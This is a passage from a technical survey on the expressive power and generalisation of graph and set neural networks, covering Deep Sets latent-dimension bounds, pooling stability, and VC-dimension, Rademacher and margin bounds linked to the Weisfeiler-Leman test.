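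Nerem and colleagues use this to prove that such networks are not universal across sizes. They build pairs of graphs from many copies of the two triangles and the six-node ring, connected so that a network that fails to separate even one copy cannot tell the whole graphs apart. With $q$ colours, six nodes all receive the same colour with probability $q^{-5}$, so this happens to both the triangles and the ring with probability $q^{-10}$. In a graph with $n$ nodes, the chance that it happens in no copy shrinks exponentially with $n/q^{10}$, so the number of independent colourings needed to tell the graphs apart grows exponentially with $n/q^{10}$.

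These graphs are contrived, and the bound is weak unless $n$ is much larger than $q^{10}$, which is 1,024 for two colours and ten billion for ten. Still, it helps show that random colours and $k$-WL, for $k \ge 2$, can each separate pairs of graphs that the other cannot. 2-WL separates all of the pairs in this construction, while random-colour networks with any fixed number of colours and colourings fail on the large ones. Conversely, for every $k$, a network with two colours can separate some graphs that $k$-WL confuses, using a single colouring, with probability above 2/3.

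Experiments suggest that unique node identifiers are often unnecessary. Nerem and colleagues trained a network on the EXP dataset with one continuous random number per node, then rounded each number to one of two values without retraining. Accuracy fell only from 98.68% to 98.62%, even though two values cannot give dozens of nodes different labels.

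## How wide a set network must be to represent every set function

A Deep Sets network compresses a set into one summed vector before computing the output, so the length of that vector (the latent dimension) limits what the network can represent. Zaheer and colleagues' theorem for countable elements suggests that a length of one is always enough, but it requires functions that no neural network can compute.

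*Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels. With 256 shades, there are $2^{2^{19}}$ such images. If the images are numbered and image number $i$ adds $4^{-i}$ to the sum, then adding image number $2^{2^{16}}$ to a set changes the sum by $4^{-2^{2^{16}}}$, which is far too little for any computer to detect.

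A better numbering doesn't solve this. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, considers the least upper bound of a set of fractions, which for a finite set is its maximum. If a one-dimensional sum determines this value, $\phi$ is discontinuous at every fraction $q$. Adding $q$ to the set $\{q-1\}$ changes the least upper bound, so it must change the sum, and $\phi(q)$ cannot be 0. The sum must also be finite for infinite sets that have an upper bound, so only finitely many fractions near $q$ can have $|\phi|$ above 1/1000, or above any other positive threshold. There are therefore fractions arbitrarily close to $q$ where $\phi$ is almost 0, although $\phi(q)$ is not.

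Networks with the usual activation functions compute only continuous functions, so the useful question is how long the summed vector must be when $\phi$ and $\rho$ are both continuous.

### The maximum needs one dimension per element

Let $M$ be the number of elements, each a real number, and $L$ the latent dimension. Wagstaff and colleagues proved that $L=M$ is enough to represent every continuous invariant function, and that for any smaller $L$ some of these functions, including the maximum, cannot be represented.

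Suppose that $\max(X)=\rho(\sum_{x\in X}\phi(x))$ for all sets of $M$ numbers, and that two sets $X$ and $Y$ have the same summed vector. Then they have the same maximum. Replacing this maximum in both sets with the same very small number changes both sums by the same amount, so the sums still agree. The new maxima, which are the second-largest elements of $X$ and $Y$, must then agree as well. Repeating this shows that $X$ and $Y$ are equal. The summed vector must therefore determine the entire set, even though the output is only its largest element.

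The increasing lists $x_1<x_2<\dots<x_M$ form an $M$-dimensional region, and a theorem of topology says that every continuous map from such a region into fewer dimensions sends two different points to the same point. For example, take $M=2$ and $L=1$, and suppose the pair $(x_1,x_2)$ moves once around a closed loop. The sum is a single number that varies continuously and returns to its starting value, so it must take the same value at two different points on the loop.

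### Recovering a set from its power sums

To show that $M$ dimensions are enough, take $\phi(x)=(x,x^2,\dots,x^M)$. The summed vector then holds the power sums $p_1=\sum x$, $p_2=\sum x^2$ and so on.

For the set $\{2,5\}$, $p_1=7$ and $p_2=29$. The product of the two numbers is $(p_1^2-p_2)/2=10$, so they are the solutions of $t^2-7t+10=0$, which are 2 and 5. For the maximum of two numbers, $\rho$ has an explicit formula:

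$$\rho(p_1,p_2)=\frac{p_1+\sqrt{2p_2-p_1^2}}{2}=\frac{7+3}{2}=5.$$

Sets of three numbers require a third power sum. The sets $\{0,4,5\}$ and $\{1,2,6\}$ both have $p_1=9$ and $p_2=41$, but their maxima are 5 and 6. Adding $p_3$ lets us recover the set. For $\{1,2,4\}$, the power sums are 7, 21 and 73, the sum of the pairwise products is $(p_1^2-p_2)/2=14$, and the product of all three elements is $(p_1^3-3p_1p_2+2p_3)/6=8$. The elements are therefore the solutions of $t^3-7t^2+14t-8=0$.

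The same method works for any $M$. Because the solutions of a polynomial equation depend continuously on its coefficients, $\rho$ can recover the set and then apply any continuous invariant function to it. Zaheer and colleagues used $M+1$ coordinates, including $x^0$. Wagstaff and colleagues dropped $x^0$, which only counts the elements.

They also showed that $M$ dimensions are enough for sets of varying size up to $M$. They chose a number $k$ outside the range of the elements and replaced each power $x^q$ with $x^q-k^q$. Apart from an additive constant, the sums of these terms are the power sums of the set padded to $M$ elements with copies of $k$, so $\rho$ can recover the set's size as well as its elements.

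### When an approximation is enough

In practice a network only has to approximate its target, which can be much easier. A single dimension is enough to approximate the maximum as closely as one likes:

$$\max(X)\ \le\ \frac1a\log\sum_{x\in X}e^{ax}\ \le\ \max(X)+\frac{\log M}{a}.$$

For 100 elements and $a=100$, the error is at most 0.046.

Other functions are hard even to approximate. For two numbers between −1 and 1, let $f(x,y)=|x-y|-1$, which ranges from −1 to 1. If $L=1$, then because $\phi$ is continuous, there is a number $z$ between −1 and 1 for which $\phi(z)$ is halfway between $\phi(-1)$ and $\phi(1)$. The pairs $(-1,1)$ and $(z,z)$ then have the same sum, $\phi(-1)+\phi(1)=2\phi(z)$, so the network gives both the same output. But $f$ is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, so the network's worst-case error is at least 1, which is no better than that of a constant output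 of 0.

Wagstaff and colleagues extended this to every $M$. Their function sorts the numbers and alternately adds and subtracts them, with a constant shift when $M$ is even. If the network is even one dimension too narrow, its worst-case error is as large as that of the best constant approximation. The theorem concerns approximation error on the worst input, so a narrower network may still have a low average error on the sets that occur in practice.

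The function is also easy for a network that sorts its inputs first, because it is then a weighted sum of the sorted inputs. The difficulty comes from processing each element separately and then adding up the results.

### Estimating a median

Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to predict the median of a set, to test how the latent dimension affects them. Unlike the mean, which needs only the total and the count, the median has no obvious formula in terms of a few sums. They drew the sets from uniform, Gaussian and Gamma distributions and varied both the set size and the latent dimension. The other layers of $\phi$ and $\rho$ had up to 1,000 units, so that the summed vector would be the bottleneck. They trained each network on 500 batches of 32 newly drawn sets and averaged the reported errors over 500 runs.

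For every set size, the error fell as the latent dimension grew and then levelled off. Wagstaff and colleagues recorded the smallest latent dimension whose error was within 10% of the lowest for that set size. This dimension grew roughly in proportion to the set size $M$ but stayed below it.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the networks had not learned to compute the median of every set. One network, trained on sets of 500 numbers with 100 latent dimensions, gave 0.5006 for evenly spaced numbers whose median was about 0.5. For 500 ones it gave 0.933 instead of 1, and for 200 ones and 300 zeros it gave 0.413 instead of 0. The network had learned an estimate that worked for the training distributions, which can discard much of the information in the set.

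Because every training set was new, the results provide little evidence about the generalisation gap. They also don't show whether a narrow network did badly because no suitable weights existed or because training failed to find them. The error had already levelled off below $M$, so the results don't show that using more than $M$ dimensions makes training easier. Wagstaff and colleagues call this only "entirely possible", because suitable functions $\phi$ and $\rho$ may exist at $L=M$ without being learnable. Factors other than width also affect training. Kimura and colleagues report that a normalisation layer designed for sets improved Deep Sets in experiments.

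### Elements with several coordinates

Points in space and the node vectors of a graph network have several coordinates, and the power sums of each coordinate separately are not enough to identify a set of such vectors, because they do not depend on how the coordinates are paired. For example, they are the same for $\{(0,0),(1,1)\}$ and $\{(0,1),(1,0)\}$, since each coordinate takes the values 0 and 1 in both sets. Power sums of $x+y$ do distinguish these two sets, because the totals are 0 and 2 in the first and 1 and 1 in the second.

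*Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea with a construction for sets of $M$ vectors with $D$ coordinates each. Its $\phi$ projects each vector onto fixed directions and takes the first $M$ powers of each projection.

Two different elements have the same projection onto a direction only if the direction is perpendicular to their difference. If the directions are in general position, at most $D-1$ of them are perpendicular to any given difference, and $M$ elements have at most $M(M-1)/2$ pairwise differences. So among $M(M-1)(D-1)/2+1$ such directions, at least one gives distinct elements distinct projections. These projections label the elements, and further projections combine the labels with each coordinate to determine which coordinate values belong to which element.

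This construction needs at most $M^5D^2$ latent dimensions, and a version that uses exponentials instead of powers needs at most $M^4D^2$. Earlier constructions used all $\binom{M+D}{M}-1$ products of the coordinates up to degree $M$. For 20 vectors with 20 coordinates each, that is about 138 billion dimensions, compared with at most 64 million for the exponential version. For 10 vectors with 10 coordinates each, the earlier constructions use 184,755 dimensions and the exponential version's bound is 1 million, so the improvement appears only for larger sets and vectors.

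The bounds may be far from tight. Wang and colleagues could rule out their power construction only for latent dimensions below $M(D+1)$, which is slightly more than the $MD$ numbers that describe the set.

### Summing over pairs

Zweig and Bruna (2022), in *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared Deep Sets with a pairwise network, which applies $\phi$ to every pair of elements before summing:

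$$f(X)=\rho\Big(\sum_{x,y\in X}\phi(x,y)\Big).$$

For $D>1$ they constructed a function that a pairwise network can approximate to any accuracy with a single summed number. The network's width grows only polynomially in $M$, $D$ and the inverse of the error, and its depth grows like $\log D$. For the same function, Deep Sets needs a latent dimension of roughly $M^{-2}e^{c\min(D,\sqrt M)}$ for some constant $c$. Below that, its mean squared error is at least 1/12, on a scale where always outputting 0 gives an error of 1, and making $\phi$ and $\rho$ wider or deeper doesn't lower this bound.

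The proof is simplest for sets of single numbers. Zweig and Bruna expand functions in products $p_sp_t$ of two power sums and arrange the coefficients in a matrix. For a Deep Sets network, this part of the output depends only on products of two of its $L$ summed features, so the matrix has rank at most $L$. The target is a scaled sum of the squares $p_t^2$ for $t$ up to $M/2$, so its matrix is a multiple of the identity, with rank $M/2$. A matrix of much lower rank cannot approximate it closely, so the network's mean squared error is at least $1-2L/M$. When each element has several coordinates, there are exponentially many power sums, so the required latent dimension is exponential too.

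Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they make different assumptions. Zweig and Bruna work with complex numbers and require analytic activation functions, which equal a power series near every point. This excludes the ReLU function $\max(0,x)$, which has a corner at 0. They conjectured that the exponential bound would hold without requiring analytic activations, but Wang and colleagues proved that it does not, even for complex numbers.

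Even when a short vector suffices for exact representation, the network may not be efficient. Wang and colleagues count only the length of the summed vector and allow $\rho$ to be any continuous function, which may require an enormous network. Zweig and Bruna bound the size of the entire pairwise network, so their positive result guarantees an efficient approximation, but they leave open whether gradient descent can find it. Pairwise networks also require a lot of computation on large sets, since a set of 1,000 points has a million ordered pairs.

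### Sum, mean and max pooling

Set networks can also pool by the mean or the maximum, but both lose the same information about repeated elements as they do when a graph network pools neighbours. If all sets have the same size, though, the mean is the sum divided by a constant, so mean pooling can represent everything that sum pooling can.

Max pooling is also limited when the set size is fixed and all elements are different. Wagstaff and colleagues proved that with fewer than $M$ latent dimensions, max pooling cannot represent the sum of $M$ numbers, even if $\phi$ and $\rho$ are discontinuous. Each coordinate of the pooled vector comes from one element, so with fewer than $M$ coordinates, at least one element supplies none. Replacing that element with a copy of another leaves the pooled vector unchanged but changes the sum.

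Sum pooling is more expressive than mean or max pooling, but it does not always predict best. Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks for Sets*, note that mean and max pooling have done better in some applications and suggest that the training procedure may be responsible. Another possible explanation is that mean and max pooling have lower estimation error because they restrict the class of functions the network can represent.

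The three operations also respond differently to changes in the input. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. Nikolentzos and Skianis compared three distances between multisets:

- The matching distance pairs up the elements and adds the distances within the pairs, plus the length of every unpaired vector.
- The earth mover's distance gives each multiset a total weight of 1 and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other.
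- The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from an element of either multiset to the nearest element of the other.

For multisets of varying size, each pooling operation is Lipschitz continuous for only one of these distances. The last column shows the effect of adding the element 10 to a multiset of 100 zeros.

| Pooling | Distance | Lipschitz constant for vectors of length $d$ | Change in the pooled value |
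|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Matching | 1 | 10 |
| Mean | Earth mover's | 1 | 0.099 |
| Maximum | Hausdorff | $\sqrt d$ | 10 |

Whole networks with mean or max pooling keep this property, but some networks with sum pooling lose it. For example, an extra element close to zero hardly affects the matching distance, but it changes the sum by about $\phi(0)$, which may not be zero.

### Different multisets with almost equal sums

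Lipschitz continuity prevents similar inputs from having very different outputs. A network also needs the reverse guarantee, that clearly different inputs do not have almost equal outputs. Injectivity is too weak to guarantee this. For example, the power sums of $\{1,1\}$ are 2 and 2, and those of $\{0.999,1.001\}$ are 2 and 2.000002. The elements differ by a thousandth, but the summed vectors differ by only two millionths.

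Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, measure how badly a network compresses such differences. They choose the weights $w$ at random and look for the smallest exponent $\alpha$ such that, for some constant $c>0$ and all multisets $X$ and $Y$,

$$\big(\mathbb E_w\,\|f(X;w)-f(Y;w)\|^2\big)^{1/2}\ \ge\ c\,d(X,Y)^\alpha,$$

where $d$ is a version of the matching distance. With $\alpha=1$, halving a small distance between the inputs at worst halves the guaranteed distance between the outputs. With $\alpha=2$, it can divide it by four.

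With a random threshold $b$, the sum $\sum_x\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ differs between the sets $\{-\varepsilon,\varepsilon\}$ and $\{-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon\}$ only when $b$ lies between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. If $b$ is above $2\varepsilon$, both sums are 0, and if it is below $-2\varepsilon$, both are $-2b$. Inside the interval, which has length $4\varepsilon$, the difference is about $\varepsilon$. The average squared difference is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^3$, and its square root to $\varepsilon^{3/2}$. Davidson and Dym proved that 3/2 is the exact exponent for ReLU sums, provided the thresholds cover the range of the elements.

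Smooth activation functions do worse, even though they can make the pooling map injective and ReLU cannot. In this example the first-order terms cancel and leave a difference of order $\varepsilon^2$. If two multisets of $n$ numbers share their first $n-1$ power sums, as $\{0,4,5\}$ and $\{1,2,6\}$ do for $n=3$, more terms cancel and the exponent is at least $n$. Davidson and Dym confirmed this behaviour numerically on multisets of 16 numbers with 15 equal power sums. At an exponent of 16, reducing a small distance to a quarter divides the difference in output by about four billion, but 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits.

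Extra width helps a ReLU network here because a single random threshold usually misses the interval where the sums differ, but with many thresholds, some are likely to fall inside it. As the width grows, the average separation stays the same but its variance shrinks. This benefit is unrelated to the minimum latent dimension.

Davidson and Dym avoid the problem by sorting. They project the elements onto a random direction, sort the results and take a weighted sum with random weights. This method has exponent 1 even if the output is a single number. They also propose an adaptive ReLU sum that places the threshold between the smallest and largest projected elements. Its exponent is still 3/2, but it no longer requires guessing the range in advance.

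### The effect of repeated pooling in graph networks

A message-passing network pools neighbours in every layer and all nodes at the end, so small differences between graphs can shrink at each step. Davidson and Dym measure the distance between graphs with a pseudometric that is zero exactly when $K$ rounds of 1-WL fail to separate them. For $K$ layers, the exponent is at least $1+(K+1)/2$ with ReLU sums and at least $2^{K+1}$ with smooth sums, which gives bounds of 3 and 16 for three layers. With sorting, the exponent is 1 at any depth.

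Good separation in each layer does not guarantee good separation by the whole network. Davidson and Dym claimed that it did in an earlier version of their paper, but withdrew the claim after other researchers found an error in the proof. They now give two graphs that two rounds of 1-WL can separate but no ReLU network with two layers of width one can. It is still not known whether sufficiently wide ReLU networks have any finite exponent.

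To test the effect on training, Davidson and Dym built pairs of trees that differ only by small changes to their leaf features, arranged so that sums nearly cancel. GIN, two other standard graph networks, and the ReLU and smooth versions scored 50% at classifying the trees, while the sorting and adaptive networks scored 100%. GIN and the smooth network can separate these trees in theory, so a lack of expressive power, as measured by 1-WL, does not explain their failure. Davidson and Dym conjecture that training has difficulty overcoming poor separation at the random starting weights, which would make this optimisation error.

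The benefit on ordinary data is much smaller. On NCI1, a collection of chemical compounds, the sorting network reached 83.6% accuracy and GIN reached 82.7%, each with a spread of nearly two points. In predicting the functions of peptides, the sorting network had an average precision of 0.694, against 0.686 for the best standard network. A standard network was slightly better at predicting the peptides' structural properties.

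Davidson and Dym also replaced GIN with the sorting network in eight subgraph networks that predict a property of molecules. The error fell in five of them, in one case from 0.126 to 0.104, but a network that used GIN had the lowest error, 0.102. Sorting had a clearer advantage in small models. When they cut the number of parameters on the structural peptide task from 500,000 to between 100,000 and 1,000, the sorting network overtook the standard one, which is consistent with its ability to separate inputs without much width.

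## Bounds that count how many graphs a network can tell apart

Classical learning theory predicts that more expressive models need more data. To calculate how much more, we need a bound on the generalisation gap that depends on expressive power. The earliest bounds for graph networks did not depend on it.

The first of these bounds, from 2018, used the VC dimension. For networks with $P$ weights and $H$ hidden units on graphs of $n$ nodes, *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the bound as a constant times $P^2H^2n^2$. In 2020 Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola derived a smaller bound from Rademacher complexity. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) gives this one as a constant times the width, the depth and the largest number of neighbours, divided by the square root of the number of training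 graphs. For a five-layer network of width 64 trained on 4,000 molecules whose atoms have at most four neighbours, this is about 20 before multiplying by the constant, but the Rademacher complexity of functions with values between −1 and 1 cannot exceed 1.

Liao, Urtasun and Zemel improved on this in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks* (2020). Their method gives a small bound if the weights are small and adding random noise to them hardly changes the output. Noise changes the output more when nodes have many neighbours, and its effect multiplies from layer to layer, so the bound for networks that average over neighbours contains a factor $d^{(l-1)/2}$, where $d-1$ is the largest number of neighbours and $l$ the number of layers. On four real data sets, the bound was lower than that of Garg and colleagues. Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues point out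 in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) that such results are hard to compare because they assume different architectures and use different parameters. None of these parameters shows which graphs a network can distinguish.

### The VC dimension on graphs of limited size

Morris, Geerts and colleagues (2023) made the connection to 1-WL in *WL meet VC*. Suppose that networks with $L$ layers can label $N$ graphs in every possible way. Then for any two of these graphs, some network gives them different labels. But a message-passing network with $L$ layers can separate only graphs that $L$ rounds of 1-WL separate. So $L$ rounds of 1-WL must distinguish all $N$ graphs from one another, whatever functions the network uses to aggregate and update.

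For the converse, take $N$ graphs that $L$ rounds of 1-WL can tell apart. Morris and colleagues construct a network for each labelling in four steps:

1. The $L$ layers reproduce the 1-WL colours on all $N$ graphs.
2. The readout adds up the node vectors and converts the sum into a single whole number, which is $c_i$ for graph $i$ and different for every graph.
3. For each $i$, two units check whether this number is at least $c_i$ and at most $c_i$, and a third outputs 1 only if both conditions hold. The result is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere.
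4. The final weights are the list of desired labels, so the output for graph $i$ is its label.

Only the final weights depend on the labelling. Changing them produces all $2^N$ labellings, so for graphs with at most $n$ nodes and $d$ yes-or-no features per node,

$$\mathrm{VCdim}=m_{n,d,L},$$

where $m_{n,d,L}$ is the largest number of such graphs that $L$ rounds of 1-WL can all tell apart.

Four graphs have exactly three nodes: the graph with no edges, the graph with one edge, the path and the triangle. If the nodes have no features, a network without message-passing layers receives the same three vectors from each graph, so its VC dimension on these graphs is 1. After one layer, the nodes can record their degrees, which are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2), and the VC dimension is 4.

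The count grows very quickly with the size of the graphs. 1-WL separates any two different trees, and there are 823,065 trees with 20 nodes, so with enough layers the VC dimension on 20-node graphs is at least that large. A standard result that Morris and colleagues quote guarantees a gap below $\varepsilon$ for VC dimension $D$ once the number of training graphs reaches a constant times $(D/\varepsilon^2)\log(D/\varepsilon)$. For these trees and a gap of 10 percentage points, that expression is more than a billion, before multiplying by the constant.

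The equality also assumes networks of unlimited width. The construction uses layers of up to $2nN$ units, about 33 million for the 20-node trees, and practical networks are far narrower.

The same argument works for more expressive architectures. A network on $k$-tuples is equivalent to message passing on a larger graph whose nodes are the tuples, so its VC dimension is the number of graphs that the corresponding $k$-WL test can tell apart. For subgraph networks and networks with motif counts, a suitable extension of 1-WL replaces the ordinary test. A stronger test separates at least as many graphs, so the VC dimension stays the same or rises.

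### Graphs of any size

If graphs can be any size, infinitely many of them are distinguishable, and networks of unlimited width have infinite VC dimension. Morris and colleagues proved that the VC dimension is still infinite for networks with two layers and vectors of length two. Daniëls and Geerts (2024), in *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs*, then showed that it is infinite even with one layer and a single number per node.

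In their first construction, the network has one adjustable whole-number weight $\gamma$. Each node outputs 1 if it has exactly $\gamma+2$ neighbours and 0 otherwise, and the readout adds up these outputs. A piecewise-linear activation function with a narrow peak performs the check. Let graph $A$ consist of a star with three leaves and a star with five, and graph $B$ of a star with four leaves and a star with five.

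| $\gamma$ | Number of neighbours detected | Output on $A$ | Output on $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

One weight therefore produces all four labellings. For $b$ graphs, the $j$-th graph contains one star for every number below $2^b$ whose $j$-th binary digit is 1, and the output on that graph is the $j$-th digit of $\gamma$. This network also uses a fixed weight of −1. With a modified sine activation, Daniëls and Geerts need only one parameter in total, as in the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$.

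For a network to label 20 graphs in every possible way, this construction needs 524,288 stars in each graph, and the largest star has more than a million leaves.

The precision of the weights also limits the VC dimension. To produce all $2^N$ labellings of $N$ graphs, a network needs a different setting of its weights for each labelling. $P$ weights of $b$ bits each have at most $2^{bP}$ settings, so $N$ is at most $bP$, or $32P$ for 32-bit weights. Morris and colleagues found a family of small two-layer networks whose VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of bits, and they recommend lower precision partly for this reason.

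They also derived a bound that allows exact real-valued weights and graphs of any size, provided that 1-WL uses a limited number of colours on each graph. For networks that sum over neighbours and have piecewise-constant activation functions,

$$\mathrm{VCdim}=O\big(P\log(puP)\big).$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights, $p$ is the number of pieces of the activation function and $u$ is the largest number of colours in any one graph. For piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which has two pieces, the bound is $L$ times as large. The bound depends on the number of colours rather than the number of nodes because nodes with the same colour have the same vector in every layer. Merging these nodes turns the network into an ordinary feedforward network with at most $u$ groups of units per layer, and a bound for such networks already exists.

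Symmetric graphs can have few colours even when they are large. If every node has the same number of neighbours and there are no node features, $u$ is 1. But $u$ appears only inside the logarithm, so the bound depends mainly on the number of weights. A five-layer ReLU network of width 64 has 41,345 weights in this setting, and with 30 colours per graph the bound is about 3 million, leaving out the constant. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) gives bounds for smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, and these bounds also depend on the number of 1-WL colours.

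### Counting classes in the training set

The VC dimension counts graphs that may never occur in the data. Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, count only the classes that occur in the training set. Let $m$ be the number of training graphs, and group together the graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish. If there are $p$ groups (not to be confused with the $p$ pieces above) and the outputs lie between −1 and 1, then

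$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_m(\mathcal F)\le\sqrt{\frac pm}.$$

The proof is short. Group $j$ contains $n_j$ graphs, all of which receive the same output $f_j$. Let $Z_j$ be the sum of the random signs in that group. For any network,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i f(G_i)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^p f_jZ_j\le\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^p|Z_j|.$$

The signs within a group partly cancel. The average of $Z_j^2$ is $n_j$, so the average of $|Z_j|$ is at most $\sqrt{n_j}$. The sum of these square roots is largest when all groups have the same size $m/p$, where it equals $p\sqrt{m/p}=\sqrt{pm}$. Dividing by $m$ gives the bound.

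If 1,000 graphs fall into 10 groups, the bound is 0.1, because the network must give the same output to about 100 graphs with conflicting random labels. If every graph has its own group, the bound is 1 and the network may be able to fit any labels. Carrasco and colleagues also show that replacing one training graph changes the complexity by at most $2/m$.

The proof applies to any architecture and any test that limits what the architecture can separate, not only to 1-WL, and a stronger test gives at least as many groups. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that greater expressive power worsens generalisation. They support this with a lower bound of $\sqrt{p/(2m)}$ for groups of equal size, but that bound also requires that the network can give the groups any combination of the outputs −1 and 1, which a network of limited width may not be able to do. Greater expressive power therefore raises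 the upper bound but not necessarily the complexity itself, and a higher complexity does not imply a higher test error.

### Gaps and test accuracy in experiments

Carrasco and colleagues leave experiments to future work, but Morris and colleagues had already published the counts needed to evaluate the bound. They trained networks of width 64 with zero to six message-passing layers on six data sets, using 90% of the graphs for training. They also counted the distinct colour histograms that 1-WL produces after as many rounds as the network has layers. A histogram records how many nodes of a graph have each colour, so this count is the number of groups $p$ for the whole data set. The table shows three of the data sets, with accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

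| Data set | Layers | Histograms | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, 4,337 graphs | 0 | 2,819 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 1.5 |
| | 3 | 4,317 | 99.4 | 82.8 | 16.6 |
| MCF-7, 27,770 graphs | 0 | 11,533 | 91.7 | 91.9 | −0.2 |
| | 4 | 27,059 | 92.0 | 92.1 | −0.1 |
| ENZYMES, 600 graphs | 1 | 595 | 66.7 | 52.3 | 14.4 |
| | 4 | 595 | 99.8 | 62.7 | 37.1 |

On Mutagenicity, a collection of molecules, three layers made the gap eleven times as large and raised test accuracy by seven points. The network with the smallest gap had the lowest test accuracy. Morris and colleagues regard this data set as support for their theory because the gap stopped growing at about the same depth as the number of histograms. However, training accuracy had also reached 99% by then, so the gap could hardly grow further unless test accuracy fell. The experiment does not distinguish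 between these two explanations.

On MCF-7, another collection of chemical compounds, the number of histograms more than doubled while the gap stayed near zero. The gap was small because the networks failed to fit the training data. Training accuracy stayed at about 92%, roughly what a network would score by always predicting the more common class.

In a separate series of runs with five layers, a network of width 16 reached 96.0% training accuracy and 93.2% test accuracy, and one of width 256 reached 99.7% and 94.0%. A network of width 64 can represent everything that one of width 16 can, by setting the extra weights to zero. The low training accuracy at width 64 is therefore due to optimisation error rather than a lack of expressive power, unless the two series differed in some unreported way.

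ENZYMES, a set of proteins in six classes, is the clearest evidence against using the count alone. One round of 1-WL already produces 595 histograms and further rounds add none, but the gap grew from 14.4 points with one layer to 37.1 with four. The extra layers let a network of fixed width compute more complicated functions of the same information, and test accuracy rose by about ten points.

The number of weights does not predict the gap well either. Increasing the width of a five-layer network from 4 to 256 on ENZYMES raised the gap from 5.7 to 43.5 points. Increasing it again to 1,024 multiplied the number of weights by about 16, and with it the VC bound, but raised the gap only to 45.5 points. Morris and colleagues note that the gap stops growing once training accuracy is nearly perfect. On all six data sets, test accuracy was higher at width 1,024 than at width 4.

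In a final experiment, Morris and colleagues trained networks to fit random labels on trees whose root has two children and whose remaining nodes are leaves attached to those children. There are just over 30 such trees with 70 nodes, and 1-WL can tell them all apart. Networks of width 64 and 256 fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but networks of width 4 did not get above 75%. The narrow networks may have had no suitable weights, or training may have failed to find them, so the result is only indirect evidence about the VC dimension.

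### The bound on ENZYMES

The 600 graphs in ENZYMES have 595 distinct histograms, so the complexity bound is $\sqrt{595/600}=0.996$. The training set contains 540 of these graphs. Removing the other 60 eliminates at most 60 histograms, so at least 535 remain, and the bound is at least $\sqrt{535/540}=0.995$.

Carrasco and colleagues' theorem covers only two-class problems, so suppose the task is to distinguish one type of enzyme from the other five. For a network that outputs −1 or 1, their result implies that with probability at least 95%,

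$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac pm}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}.$$

The last term allows for an unrepresentative training set and is 0.175 for 540 graphs. Even with no training errors, the bound on the test error is about 1.17, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

A stronger test could hardly change the bound, since separating all 540 training graphs would only raise $\sqrt{p/m}$ from at least 0.995 to 1. The bound on ENZYMES is therefore practically the same for 2-WL networks, subgraph networks, networks with motif counts and ordinary message passing, so it cannot explain any difference in their test error. The bound is no better on Mutagenicity, where 4,317 histograms among 4,337 graphs give 0.998. It would fall to 0.1 only if each group contained 100 graphs on average.

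The argument from random image labels applies here too, so a more careful proof would not solve the problem. A wide enough network can fit coin-flip labels on nearly all the graphs in ENZYMES, so any bound that depends only on the histograms must allow for a gap of about 50 points. Ayday and colleagues make the related point that bounds of this kind are loose because they do not take the training process into account. A tighter bound must use more information, such as the margin of the trained network or how closely the labels follow the structure of the graphs.

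## Bounds that measure how far apart a network places the classes

As expressive power grows, a bound based on the number of graphs a network can distinguish can only get worse, but a bound based on the margin can also improve, because new features may move the classes further apart.

### From the margin to a sample size

*Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (Franks, Morris and colleagues, 2024) applies a classical result to networks that turn each graph into a vector and then separate two classes with a hyperplane. If the vectors lie in a ball of radius $r$, and hyperplanes can give $m$ of them every possible labelling with margin $\lambda$, then $m$ is at most of order $r^2/\lambda^2$, however many coordinates the vectors have.

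The proof is short for hyperplanes through the centre of the ball. For every choice of signs $\sigma_i=\pm1$, some unit vector $w$ satisfies $\sigma_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge\lambda$ for all $i$. Adding up these inequalities gives

$$m\lambda\le w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_ix_i\le\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_ix_i\Big\|.$$

Averaged over all choices of signs, the squared length on the right is $\sum\|x_i\|^2$, which is at most $mr^2$. Some choice of signs therefore makes the length at most $r\sqrt m$, so $m\lambda\le r\sqrt m$ and $m\le r^2/\lambda^2$. This limit can be reached. For example, it is 100 when $r=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, and any division of 100 perpendicular unit vectors into two classes has a margin of at least 0.1.

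The ordinary VC dimension does not depend on margins, so Franks and colleagues use classifiers that give no answer for points within $\lambda$ of the hyperplane. The VC dimension of these classifiers is $r^2/\lambda^2$ up to a constant factor, so the guarantee is useful only when the training set is considerably larger than this ratio.

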